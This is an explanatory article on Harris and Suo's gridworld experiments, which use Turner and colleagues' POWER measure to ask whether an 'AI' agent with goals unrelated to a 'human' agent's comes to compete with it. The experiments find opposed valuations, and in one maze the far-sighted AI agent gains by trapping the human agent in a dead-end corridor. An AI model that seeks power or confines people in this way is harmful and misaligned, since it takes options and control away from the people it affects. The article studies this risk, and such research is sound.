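# Whether and When Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems Develop Competitive Dynamics Without Direct Interaction

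## What would it mean for learning agents to compete without touching each other?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or *agent*, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favor the actions that bring more reward. Designers sometimes make agents compete on purpose, as in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss. Here we consider cases where two agents have unrelated goals and cannot push or block each other, yet one may do worse because the other is there.

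### One agent on a grid, then two

In a simple example, one agent moves on a three-by-three grid. The *state* is the cell the agent occupies. Its *actions* are to move up, down, left or right, where the walls allow, or to stay put. A *reward function* assigns a number to each cell, and the agent's "goal" is just this function. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The agent learns by trying actions, recording the results, and revising its policy.

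When rewards keep arriving forever, the agent's objective is usually the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The agent is short-sighted when γ is near 0 and becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), explains this objective in detail.

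Suppose the top right cell gives a reward of 1 per step and every other cell gives none. An agent in the bottom left corner needs four steps to get there, and an agent in the centre needs two. With γ = 0.9, the best possible return is about 6.6 from the corner and 8.1 from the centre. But with γ = 0.1, the best return from the centre is a hundred times that from the corner. The best return available from a state is the state's *value*, and a cell that gives no reward can still have a high value if it leads to one that does.

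Now suppose a second agent is added to the grid, and the two can occupy the same cell. A *joint state* specifies the positions of both agents, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Both agents act at once, and their actions together move the system from one joint state to the next. Each agent has its own reward function, which may depend on the whole joint state, including the other agent's position.

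Each agent is now part of the other's environment. Suppose Agent 1 stays in the centre of the grid while Agent 2, in the top left corner, chooses at random among its three options (right, down, stay). Agent 1's action "stay" then leads to three different joint states with probability one third each. If Agent 2 later learns always to go right, the same action by Agent 1 in the same joint state leads to one successor with certainty. The rules of the grid are the same; only Agent 2's policy has changed. In what Albrecht and colleagues call independent learning, each agent learns only from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. To such a learner, the environment itself seems to change, and learning may never converge.

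The agents are not yet competing. If Agent 1's reward depends only on its own cell, and Agent 2 cannot get in its way, the 81 joint states fall into nine groups, one for each cell Agent 1 can occupy. All nine states in a group are worth the same to Agent 1, so it can ignore Agent 2 without losing any reward.

### Contact and the other channels

*Direct interaction* means that one agent acts on another's body or movement, by blocking, pushing, tagging or freezing it. For example, in some of the gridworlds in Edouard Harris and Simon Suo's *Instrumental convergence* (2022), two agents cannot occupy the same cell, so an agent standing in a corridor forces the other to go around. Without that rule, the agents can pass through each other.

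Agents that can pass through each other can still affect each other, and *indirect coupling* covers all the ways they do. The most abstract form works through rewards alone. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, studies games in which a player's next position depends only on that player's own position and action, so no player can hold another in place. The reward, however, may depend on every player's position and action, as when firms face a common price or radio transmitters crowd one frequency. Etesami points out that independent movement does not make the game separable, because a player's payoff can still depend on everyone else's behaviour to any degree. The version of the Harris and Suo grid in which agents can pass through each other is of this type. Harris and Suo attach a separate reward to every joint state,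 so when one agent takes a step, the other faces a new set of rewards over the cells it could move to.

A shared stock is more familiar. In level-based foraging, a test environment that runs through the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, robots on a grid collect items, and an item disappears once somebody has collected it. In the version the textbook uses, only the robots that took part in a collection receive the reward, which gives each robot a reason to get there first. The race would go on just the same if the robots could walk through each other. (Some items need several robots at once, so the same robots also have reason to cooperate.)

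Limited capacity resembles a shared stock, except that past use does not reduce what is available now. A road or a processor slows down as users multiply and recovers when they leave, whereas a fish stock recovers little, if at all, overnight after the boats leave. Crowding therefore lowers agents' rewards immediately, but depletion may lower them long after the action that caused it, and a short-sighted learner gives that delayed loss almost no weight.

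Finally, an agent can change the surroundings. For example, it might push a crate aside on the way to its goal and leave it in another agent's path. The line between direct and indirect interaction is not entirely sharp here, because a crate can block a corridor as well as an agent's body can. It seems best to count this as indirect, since the first agent acted on the crate and may be far away when the second arrives.

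Ecologists have long drawn a similar line. In *exploitative competition*, which *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition* describes as working through the depletion of a common resource, individuals affect each other only through how much is left. In *interference competition*, they act against each other directly, such as through aggression or the release of toxins. An animal that feeds by day can compete exploitatively with one that feeds by night, even if they never meet. These two categories don't quite cover learning agents, though. Exploitative competition is only one of several kinds of indirect coupling, because it requires something that runs low, and nothing runs low on the ghostly grid.

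Biologists' experimental method carries over to learning agents better than their vocabulary does. *Factor in Fear*, a laboratory study of spadefoot toad tadpoles, tried to separate the two kinds of competition by varying whether rivals could interfere with each other directly. The tadpoles grew significantly worse than rivals of a carnivorous form when both direct interference and competition for food were possible. The effects of competition did not differ in the other combinations of treatment and rival. The comparison is even easier with simulated agents, because an experimenter can remove one channel of competition and leave the rest alone. They can let the agents overlap, refill the stock after every harvest, widen the road, or make each agent's reward depend only on its own cell. If removing a channel ends the conflict, that channel was responsible for it.

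### Four meanings of "competition"

So far, "competition" has meant any case in which one agent is worse off because of another. Researchers use the word for at least four different findings, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One sense of competition is *opposed valuations*. Each of the 81 joint states has a value to Agent 1 and a value to Agent 2. If the states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, the two sets of values are negatively correlated. Harris and Suo's agents compete in this sense, with each state's value averaged over many possible goals, a measure Harris and Suo call POWER. The finding is about these values, so neither agent has to have done anything to the other, and an observer watching them move might see no sign of competition.

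*Learned overuse* is a finding about behaviour. Each agent draws on a common stock at the rate that is best for itself, and together they take more than would maximise their total long-run reward. Researchers can show this by comparing the agents' actual total with what the same agents would receive under jointly chosen policies. Overuse does not require hostility, since a harvester might learn the same policy if a leak were draining the stock instead of another harvester.

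*Acts aimed at a rival* benefit an agent because the other agent loses. Strong evidence of such an act is that the agent gives something up to perform it, and stops performing it when retrained with the rival absent or unable to profit. These acts do not require contact. A forager that empties a patch only when a rival is near, and gets no reward from the patch, is harming the rival by reducing the resources available to it. A single episode proves little, because a robot that takes an item just before another reaches it may have done so only for the item's own reward.

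*Failure to coordinate* looks like competition from outside because every agent ends up with less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes the two by the agents' goals. It defines miscoordination as a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. This distinction is sensible, but agents can also fail to coordinate when their goals are merely compatible. The Stag Hunt, an old example from game theory, shows how learning produces this failure.

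Two hunters each choose stag or hare. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, each gets 4 if both choose stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 if the other chooses stag and 2 if the other also chooses hare. A lone stag hunter gets nothing. Stag is therefore the better choice only if the partner picks it more than two times in three. Early in training both agents choose roughly at random, so stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5. Both start to choose hare more often, which lowers the other's average reward for choosing stag. The agents may end up with 2 each when they could have had 4, although neither had anything to gain from the other's loss.

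Coordination failure and overuse both produce a low total reward. A researcher can tell them apart by starting the agents at the better joint outcome and letting them continue learning. Stag hunters will tend to stay there, since a hunter who switches to hare reduces their own reward from 4 to 3. Harvesters who start at a restrained level will tend to increase their harvest again, because each gains by taking a little more. Low total reward alone therefore doesn't show that agents competed, since they may only have failed to coordinate.

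### When competition is impossible

Two agents cannot compete if each one's next position and reward depend only on its own position and action. Agent 2's policy then has no effect on Agent 1's return. The value of a joint state to Agent 1, generally V₁(s₁, s₂), reduces to V₁(s₁), and Agent 1's best policy is the same whether or not Agent 2 exists. The agents have no shared resource to overuse, no way to harm each other, and nothing to coordinate. Their valuations cannot be opposed either, because each depends only on that agent's own cell, which makes their correlation over all 81 joint states exactly zero. If an experiment on such a grid finds a nonzero correlation, the agents must be coupled in some way, even if nobody intended it.

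Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) state this formally in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* for teams of agents that share one objective. If each agent fully observes its own local state, and if state transitions, observations and rewards are all independent, the team's problem splits into separate single-agent problems. If any one of the independence conditions fails, the problem is no longer guaranteed to split.

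Their main example is a pair of Mars rovers on opposite sides of the planet. The rovers are too far apart to touch, but if both examine the same kind of rock, the second set of data adds little to the first, so the value of what one rover does depends on what the other has done. This dependence need not mean conflict, because one rover's data can also make the other's more valuable. Two pictures of the same area, for example, can be worth more together than apart because they help to build a three-dimensional model.

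A negative correlation between agents' valuations is a sign of competition only where at least one of the agents can move the world from one of the states being compared to another. Becker and colleagues allow for outside features, such as weather or the time of day, that affect the agents but that no agent can affect. If rain is good for one agent and bad for another, their valuations will be opposed across rainy and dry states, but it would be odd to call them competitors, since neither can change the weather. On a bare grid the condition holds, because the joint state consists only of the agents' own positions.

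For any two agents that never touch, then, the question is which indirect channel connects them and whether it makes one agent's gain the other's loss. Worried about advanced AI, Harris and Suo ask in their series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, whether AIs that learn faster than people will "compete with us by default". In the opening post, they ask more carefully when one should expect cooperative or competitive interactions to emerge between a human and an AI if nobody has arranged for either. They used two agents on a grid to represent the human and the AI, gave them unrelated goals, and at first let them walk through each other.

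## How can competition be measured when two agents' goals are unrelated?

When two agents have unrelated goals, a single run reveals little about whether they compete, because the joint states that give Agent 1 high rewards may also give Agent 2 high rewards in one run but not in the next, when the goals are different. Harris and Suo therefore asked whether the states most valuable to one agent, averaged over all the goals it might have, are the least valuable to the other. To answer this, they needed a measure of how valuable a state is to an agent whose goal is unknown, and one already existed for a single agent.

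### What a position is worth when the goal is unknown

The number comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who named it POWER, in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word. They start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with most things the person might want. Someone in handcuffs has little, because most goals have become harder to pursue. For an agent in state s, the definition is

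POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function picked at random from some distribution, and R(s) is the reward it gives in state s. V*(s) is the best discounted return the agent can get from s if R is its goal. E is the average over that distribution.

The agent collects R(s) for starting in s, which it had no control over, so Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) and count only later rewards. Those rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

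Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay put or move to a second state and remain there can choose the better of two draws, so its POWER is 2/3 on average. Turner and colleagues also describe a case in between, where the agent can step into the second state but must come straight back. If the second state has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. POWER is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent and about 0.58 for a very far-sighted one.

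As a simple example of calculating POWER on the three-by-three grid, suppose that one cell gives a reward of 1 per step, the others give nothing, and the rewarded cell is equally likely to be any of the nine. If the agent is in the rewarded cell or next to it, it can collect 1 on every later step, so that goal counts as 1 in the average. With γ = 0.9, a rewarded cell two steps away counts as 0.9, one three steps away as 0.81, and one four steps away as about 0.73. No cell is more than two steps from the centre, where POWER is 0.96. In a corner it is 0.89. With γ = 0.1 the gap is much wider, 0.60 against 0.37. These are averages over goals, and an agent whose rewarded cell is a corner would still do better starting in that corner than in the centre.

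Harris and Suo used a richer set of goals, in which every state has its own random reward between 0 and 1. For a single, very short-sighted agent, POWER is then roughly the expected highest reward among the cells it can occupy on the next step. It can reach three cells from a corner (counting the one it is in), four from the middle of a side, and five from the centre, so its POWER is about 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 respectively. For a very far-sighted agent, a few steps' delay barely reduces the value of a reward, so its POWER is close to 9/10, the expected highest reward among all nine cells, wherever it starts.

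The discount factor also affects which positions give an agent the most POWER in a larger world. In the maze Harris and Suo used, a short-sighted agent has the most POWER at local junctions, where it has several moves available at once. A far-sighted agent has the most near the centre of the whole maze, even if junctions elsewhere offer more immediate moves.

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if every goal in the distribution were to stay in one dead end, that dead end would have the most POWER. They still prefer POWER to *empowerment*, an older measure of how much an agent's actions determine its future state, and describe situations where they think only POWER matches intuition.

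"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its main theorems for a single agent. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The paper also conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. But it acknowledges that there was not yet a formal understanding of whether, when or why an agent that seeks POWER tends to take power away from others.

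### Why a second agent breaks the definition

In a world with one agent, the reward function determines a single optimal value V*(s) for each state s. If there are two agents, the best Agent 1 can do depends on Agent 2's policy, and Agent 2's best policy depends on Agent 1's. The usual solution is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies such that neither agent could do better by changing only its own. One could then define each agent's value as its expected return at the equilibrium.

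However, a game may have several equilibria with different values. The Stag Hunt has one in which both hunters choose stag and get 4 each, and another in which both choose hare and get 2 each. In a third, each hunter chooses stag with probability 2/3 and gets about 2.7 on average. The value of being at the start of a Stag Hunt therefore depends on which equilibrium is used, and the definition of POWER does not specify one. Harris and Suo cite this as their reason for not simply carrying over the single-agent definition.

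Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner had met the same difficulty the year before. Writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, they avoided it by taking everyone's behaviour as given. A *strategy profile*, σ, specifies how each player acts. Player i's POWER is then the best average reward that i could get while the others keep to their part of the profile:

POWER(i, σ) = E[max over a of fᵢ(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

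In this formula, t is player i's *type*, which determines what i wants, and a is an action. The symbol σ₋ᵢ means the strategies of everyone except i, and fᵢ is i's expected reward. The average runs over i's possible types.

In the post's example of a group project, how well you can expect to do depends on whether your teammates carry out your wishes, pursue their own, or sabotage you, and your POWER changes accordingly. Turner first considered a stricter definition, under which power is what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts. By that definition, a player in a stag hunt always has a power of 2, because hunting hare guarantees at least that payoff. Under the post's definition, the player has 4 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if the partner hunts hare, which seems closer to what people mean by having an opportunity.

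A player's POWER doesn't depend on the player's own strategy, so a poor player has as much POWER as a good one facing the same opponents.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

Stavrianos and Turner proved that in a *constant-sum* game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. Their total POWER equals c exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

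Each player's best possible average reward, given the other players' strategies, is at least as high as the average reward it actually gets. The actual rewards add up to c, so the best possible rewards add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only if no player could do better by changing its own strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, for example, two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. If the coins match, Even wins 1 and Odd loses 1. If they differ, Odd wins 1 and Even loses 1. The payoffs always sum to 0, so c = 0. At the equilibrium, both players randomise evenly. No strategy averages more than 0 against an opponent who does this, so each player has POWER 0 and their total POWER is also 0.

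If Even always plays heads while Odd goes on randomising, Even's POWER is still 0, but Odd's is 1 because Odd could win every round by playing tails. The sum is therefore 1. Odd isn't winning more than before, so the extra 1 is an opportunity that Odd hasn't taken. If both players always show heads, the sum rises to 2, because Even is already winning every round and Odd could win every round by switching.

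The theorem led Stavrianos and Turner to a broader idea they call *power-scarcity*, that one player's POWER tends to fall when another's rises. They also suggested that total POWER tends to fall as players' strategies improve, because better players make fewer mistakes that others can exploit. This is only a tendency, even in matching pennies. If both players always show heads and Odd then switches to always showing tails, Odd wins every round and could not do better. But Even could also win every round by switching to tails, so total POWER is still 2.

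The commenter adamShimi was underwhelmed, and objected that the theorem restates the obvious, because if not everyone can win, better play by one person leaves the others less able to get what they want. Turner replied that the result hadn't been obvious beforehand. Turner had expected the players' POWER in a constant-sum game to always add up to the same constant, and didn't believe the theorem at first. Turner also saw value in proving an intuitive conclusion with the same notion of power as the single-agent results. adamShimi then admitted missing the part about untaken opportunities, and was "a bit more excited" about the formalism.

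Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, raised what seems a better objection. This definition gives the players more total power when they all play badly, even though bad play can't increase their total reward if that total is fixed. Kokotajlo suggested counting each player's share of the total power instead. Turner thought that would be misleading, because it would make the total constant when it actually varies. If POWER is meant to measure opportunities, Turner seems right, since a bad opponent does create opportunities. But high total POWER is not evidence that the players are doing well.

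The greater difficulty is that the theorem covers constant-sum games, so it doesn't apply to agents with unrelated goals. If each agent's reward in a joint state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the two rewards can add up to anything from 0 to 2, so some joint states are excellent for both agents and others are bad for both. When a reader asked whether power-scarcity holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos answered that this was a conjecture and that they had so far proved only a limiting case. Stavrianos added that the question mattered because, if power is scarce in general, an AI whose goals were roughly unrelated to human goals would still have an incentive to compete with humanity for power.

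### Training one agent at a time

Harris and Suo studied agents with unrelated goals in a world where agents move repeatedly. They dealt with multiple equilibria by having the agents take turns learning. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI.

1. Draw two reward functions, R_H for H and R_A for A. On the three-by-three grid, each consists of 81 numbers, one for every joint state.
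2. Let A move at random, choosing each available action with equal probability. This is A's *seed policy*. Find the policy π_H that earns H the most reward, by R_H, against this random A.
3. Freeze π_H. Find the policy π_A that earns A the most reward, by R_A, against the frozen H.
4. Put π_H and π_A together in the same world, and work out each agent's return from every joint state.

Harris and Suo repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results. Differences in learning speed motivate the procedure. People learn much faster than evolution changes their surroundings, so nature appears fixed while H learns. At that stage nobody has built the AI, and its parts behave like any other part of nature. A powerful AI would presumably learn much faster than people do, so H appears fixed while A learns.

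At each stage, then, only one agent is learning, and nothing else changes. That is an ordinary single-agent problem, with one best value for each state, and nobody has to choose between equilibria. The two POWER formulas are

POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_A(s | π_A, π_H) − R_A(s)]

where V_H and V_A are the returns from step 4 and the averages run over pairs of reward functions.

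POWER_A and POWER_H measure different things, although their formulas look alike. A's policy is the best possible against H, so POWER_A still measures the best A could do. H's policy was the best possible against an A that moved at random, but A no longer does. POWER_H therefore measures what H gets by keeping its old policy, and H might do better if it could learn again. Stavrianos and Turner's definition would use H's best response to A instead. Under Harris and Suo's definition, H may have low POWER in some state partly because its policy is out of date.

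In the Stag Hunt, the procedure arrives at a single answer, but that answer depends on the seed policy. H trains with a partner who chooses at random. Hare gives a higher average reward against this partner, so H learns to choose hare. A then trains with a partner who always chooses hare, and learns to choose hare too, so each gets 2. If A had started out always choosing stag, H would have learned stag, A would have stayed with stag, and each would have got 4.

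In matching pennies, A's seed policy determines whether A can exploit H. Suppose H plays Even, so it wins when the pennies match. If A's seed policy is random, heads and tails are equally good for H, and Harris and Suo's rule for ties is to choose evenly between them. H therefore randomises, and A gains nothing by learning. If A's seed policy is always to show heads, H learns to do the same. A then learns to show tails and wins every round.

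Harris and Suo used the random seed policy in all the two-agent experiments they reported. In early tests, the choice of seed policy affected the results fairly strongly, mostly because deterministic seed policies made H easier for A to exploit. On their grids, even the random seed policy gives H little protection, because H's rewards are random decimals. Two actions almost never tie, so H nearly always ends up with a predictable policy.

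H and A also have unequal knowledge. A trains against H's exact learned policy, while H learns as though A would never learn anything. In the discussion under their post, the authors accepted that this setup describes an extreme case, in which the AI learns vastly faster than people do, and fits a transitional period much less well. They also conceded that their definition is of little use for a chess game between two roughly equal players.

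The agents here learn only in a loose sense, because Harris and Suo compute their policies by value iteration instead of having them explore the grid by trial and error. Value iteration calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeats this until the values settle. The distinction is relevant to a warning now at the top of Stavrianos and Turner's article on Turner's website. Turner now considers it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying a trained system's goal, because rewards during training shape the system's workings without necessarily becoming what it pursues. An agent with an exactly optimal policy does behave as if reward were its goal, so the warning doesn't affect the calculation of POWER. It matters more when applying the results to trained systems.

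Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, has released the code for estimating POWER as a toolkit called POWERplay. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a metric of human power, based on the goals people might have, that an AI system would try to increase. Harris and Suo's agents have no such aim. A improves H's prospects only as far as its own reward function happens to lead it to.

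### Two correlations

Harris and Suo summarise an experiment with two numbers, one of which is the *goal correlation*, β, the correlation between the two agents' rewards. β is 1 when the agents always have identical reward functions and 0 when their goals are independent, meaning that knowing all of H's rewards would reveal nothing about A's. For values in between, Harris and Suo give the agents identical reward functions with probability β and independent ones the rest of the time. As a result, each state's POWER changes linearly as β goes from 0 to 1.

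The *POWER correlation*, α, is the correlation between POWER_H and POWER_A over all joint states. On the small grid, one could plot 81 dots, one for each joint state, with H's POWER on the horizontal axis and A's on the vertical. If the dots tend to fall from left to right, α is negative and the agents' valuations are opposed.

The experimenter chooses β, the correlation between the two agents' rewards across many random draws of goals. One then measures α, the correlation between the agents' POWER across joint states, after averaging over all those goals. Because the two correlations are taken over different things, uncorrelated goals can still lead to correlated POWER.

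In two cases, α follows from the set-up without any experiment. If β = 1, the agents always receive the same reward, so their POWER is equal in every state and α = 1. If the agents are not coupled at all, α = 0. Harris and Suo's agents fit neither case when their goals are independent (β = 0), because they are still coupled through their rewards. Harris and Suo call a negative α at β = 0 *instrumental misalignment by default*.

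Harris and Suo warn that two agents' rewards can be highly correlated even when the agents disagree about the best outcomes. Suppose each state gets its pair of rewards from a list of 100 equally likely pairs. In 99 of the pairs, both agents receive the same amount, from 0.01 to 0.99. In the last pair, A receives 1 and H receives nothing. The correlation β is about 0.94, so the agents look closely aligned. But if A is far-sighted and can bring about a state of the last kind and keep the world there, it will, and H will get nothing from then on. Harris and Suo therefore consider correlation good enough for their simple examples but not for any real application.

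The POWER correlation can also hide conflict. Harris and Suo point out that two friends who play the building game Minecraft together may have a positive α overall, because each benefits from what the other builds. They can still want the same block of gold, which only one of them can mine. α also doesn't measure how much is at stake. It could be −1 even if H's POWER varied only between 0.700 and 0.701 across the whole grid, so interpreting it also requires looking at the POWER values.

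## What happened when agents with unrelated goals shared a gridworld?

Harris and Suo ran their procedure in the three-by-three grid, with its 81 joint states, and in a seven-by-seven maze with 31 open cells. Two agents can share a cell, so the maze has 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. In each world, they calculated both agents' POWER in every joint state, and then the correlation α between the two sets of values.

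As before, each agent has its own random reward for every joint state. Value iteration finds the policies exactly, so no agent does badly because it was undertrained.

### Nine cells

Harris and Suo first gave the agents identical goals on the small grid. α has to be 1 in that case, so the run was mostly a check on the method, but it also showed how the agents' positions affect POWER. H had the most POWER when both agents were in the centre, and less when either was on a side or in a corner. A's position affected H's POWER slightly more than H's own position did. H's POWER was 0.9206 with A in the centre and H in the top left corner, and 0.9139 with H in the centre and A in a corner.

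Harris and Suo describe this as the human trusting the AI to look after its interests, but the order of training suggests a more literal explanation. H learned its policy for a partner that moves at random, while A's policy takes H's actual moves into account. A will therefore make better use of an extra option than H would, and since they share a goal, both benefit more when A has it.

This harmony also depends on A having perfect information. A reader asked about two agents that want the same house built but don't fully understand each other. Each might protect itself and gather resources to make sure the house gets built correctly, and they might fight over those resources. The reply was that the model provides little insight into this case.

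When the agents had independent goals, the effect of A's position on H reversed. Of the three joint states Harris and Suo compared in detail, H's POWER was highest with H in the centre and A in a corner, lower with both in the centre, and lowest with H in a corner. In general, the more moves A had available, the less POWER H had. α was about −0.5, even though the goals were unrelated and neither agent could get in the other's way.

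A's POWER was also highest when A was in the centre and lowest when A was in a corner, but H's position had almost no effect on it. Harris and Suo think this is because H's policy is fixed and predictable, so A can exploit it almost perfectly from any starting point. They saw the same pattern fairly often, but not always, in their other experiments.

The conflict is therefore lopsided. Harris and Suo fairly describe the negative correlation when they write that each agent, on average, places high value on states to which the other gives low value. Nearly all of this correlation comes from A's position, because A does better in the centre and H does worse when A is there. If H could choose where A started, it would put A in a corner, whereas A would gain almost nothing by choosing where H started.

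An α of −0.5 means that a linear relationship with A's POWER accounts for about a quarter of the variation in H's POWER, since that share is the square of the correlation. The correlation is weaker because H's POWER also depends heavily on H's own position, which barely affects A's POWER. A's position could therefore still have a very regular effect on H.

### How similar do the goals have to be?

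Harris and Suo then varied the goal correlation β from 0 to 1 on the same grid. α rose smoothly from about −0.5 to 1, crossing zero at a β of about 0.2. They conclude that a human would need non-trivial effort to align an AI's goals just to stop the two agents' valuations from being opposed.

At β = 0.2, the agents have identical reward functions in one draw out of five and unrelated ones in the other four. No individual A partly shares the human's goals. When the goals are unrelated, the conflict is exactly as strong as at β = 0. The average over all draws looks neutral only because it includes the draws with identical reward functions.

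Written out, the linear relation between β and each state's POWER is

POWER_β(s) = β · POWER₁(s) + (1 − β) · POWER₀(s)

POWER₁ is the value when the agents' goals are identical, and POWER₀ is the value when they are independent. Suppose that moving A from a corner to the centre raises H's POWER by 4 units if the goals are identical and lowers it by 1 unit if they are independent. The two effects cancel at β = 0.2, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If the move raised H's POWER by only 1 unit under identical goals, the effects would cancel at β = 0.5.

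H's position also affects α, so α doesn't reach zero exactly where these effects cancel. Once some draws give the agents identical goals, both benefit a little when H is in the centre, and this pushes α up. α can therefore reach zero, which Harris and Suo call "instrumentally neutral", while H is still slightly worse off, on average, when A has more options.

A different way of mixing goals might also move the threshold. For example, one could toss a biased coin separately for each joint state and copy H's reward to A whenever it lands heads. β would stay the same, but every A would share some of H's rewards, and its policy would reflect that. Harris and Suo acknowledge that the shape of their curve depends strongly on the mixing scheme. The experiment shows that some β below 1 is enough to bring α up to zero on this grid, but there's no reason to expect the threshold to be 0.2 elsewhere.

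### The maze

The maze has dead ends, corridors and junctions, so an agent's options vary more from cell to cell than on the small grid. Harris and Suo used only independent goals in the maze and gave both agents the same discount factor. They began with short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1).

In one comparison, with H in the same cell, H's POWER was 0.680 when A was in a corridor and 0.653 when A was at a junction, where A had more moves available. This was typical of the maze. H had the most POWER when it was at a junction and A was at a dead end. A also had the most POWER at a junction, and again H's position made little difference to A's POWER.

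α was about −0.54, close to the result on the small grid. The amount at stake was modest, at least in the comparison above. H lost 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4% of its POWER, when A was at the junction instead of in the corridor.

With far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), POWER depended on how central a cell was in the whole maze. H generally had more POWER when it was near the centre and less when A was near the centre. α was still negative but weaker, at about −0.32. α² was 0.10, compared with 0.29 for the short-sighted agents, so H's and A's POWER were much less closely related.

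This is somewhat surprising, because Harris and Suo had seen a single far-sighted agent's POWER concentrate in a few central cells and taken this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for those cells. But when agents can overlap, both can stand in the same central cell, so the concentration of POWER in a few cells doesn't by itself make those cells scarce.

### When the agents cannot share a cell

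To see what physical contact would add, Harris and Suo then forbade the agents from sharing a cell. This *no-overlap rule* leaves 31 × 30 = 930 joint states. One might expect it to make the conflict worse, since it gives each agent a way to obstruct the other. It did so only for far-sighted agents. These are the values of α in the maze with independent goals:

| Discount factor of both agents | Overlap allowed | Overlap forbidden |
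|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the no-overlap rule matters mainly when they are next to each other. In the comparison above, A's corridor cell was right beside H, so the rule stopped H from moving in that direction, and H's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640. With A at the junction, H's POWER barely changed, from 0.653 to 0.651. Under the rule, H therefore had more POWER when A was at the junction, even though A had more options there.

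Being next to H also reduced A's POWER, so adjacent positions were bad for both agents. States that are bad for both make the correlation between their valuations less negative. A rule that lets agents obstruct each other can therefore bring their valuations closer together.

Harris and Suo's description of the agents as "collaborating" to avoid each other seems too strong, since each agent has more POWER when the other is further away. The rule also didn't remove the original conflict. α remained clearly negative, presumably because A's options still reduced H's POWER whenever the agents were far apart.

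The two columns don't cover the same set of states, because the no-overlap rule removes the 31 joint states in which the agents share a cell. These are only about 3% of the total, so they probably don't explain all of the change in α, but the changes in α are also small. Recalculating α for the original maze without those 31 states would show how much of the change they explain.

### The blocked corridor

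With far-sighted agents, the no-overlap rule moved α the other way, from −0.32 to −0.45. Harris and Suo traced this to a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. If H is inside the corridor and A stands at the exit, H can't get out. In one of their examples, A is two steps from being able to block the exit. H's POWER is much lower in the two corridor cells where A could trap it than in other cells, and A's POWER is highest when H is in either of those two cells.

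A can benefit from trapping H even though their goals are unrelated, because A's rewards depend on the joint state, which includes H's position. For some of A's possible goals, the best joint states are ones in which H is in the corridor, and blocking the exit may be the only way to keep it there. The harm to H is a side effect. By the definitions used earlier, blocking the exit is direct interaction, but it isn't an act aimed at a rival, because A gains from H's position and not from H's lower reward.

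A's high POWER near the corridor means that being able to trap H is useful for enough of A's possible goals to raise the average. Harris and Suo's maps of POWER don't show how often A closes the exit or how long H stays trapped.

Harris and Suo also varied the discount factor. At lower values of γ, being able to block the corridor had no visible benefit for A's POWER. The benefit appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised them. They mention this as an informal observation and don't present the data.

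It makes sense that blocking needs a high discount factor. A may have to give up better rewards elsewhere during the few steps it takes to close the exit, but the benefit can then last as long as A stays there. The first ten steps make up about 65% of the weight in A's POWER at γ = 0.9 but only about 10% at γ = 0.99, so at the higher value a small, lasting advantage can outweigh a considerable early loss.

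The suddenness is harder to explain. A's best policy for any one goal can switch at a particular discount factor γ, but POWER averages over a continuous range of goals, which should smooth out the individual switches, so "abrupt" must mean a steep rise rather than a true jump. Harris and Suo attribute the change to A becoming far-sighted enough to "realize" the advantage of blocking. That may be right, but H had the same γ as A, so H's policy was changing too. Raising γ for A alone would show whether A's foresight is responsible.

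The change in α also may not generalise to other layouts. A can trap H in only a handful of joint states, where A has high POWER and H has low POWER, but a few such extreme points can noticeably shift a correlation. These states exist because this maze has a corridor that one agent can block. An open grid has no such corridor, so the no-overlap rule might not increase conflict between far-sighted agents there.

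The two values of −0.45 in the table show why α isn't enough by itself. α reached this value for the short-sighted agents because adjacent positions were bad for both, and for the far-sighted agents partly because one could imprison the other. Someone who looked only at the correlations would think the two situations were equally competitive.

### How far the results go

Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They regard the results as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. They ran hundreds of experiments and had room to describe only a few in detail.

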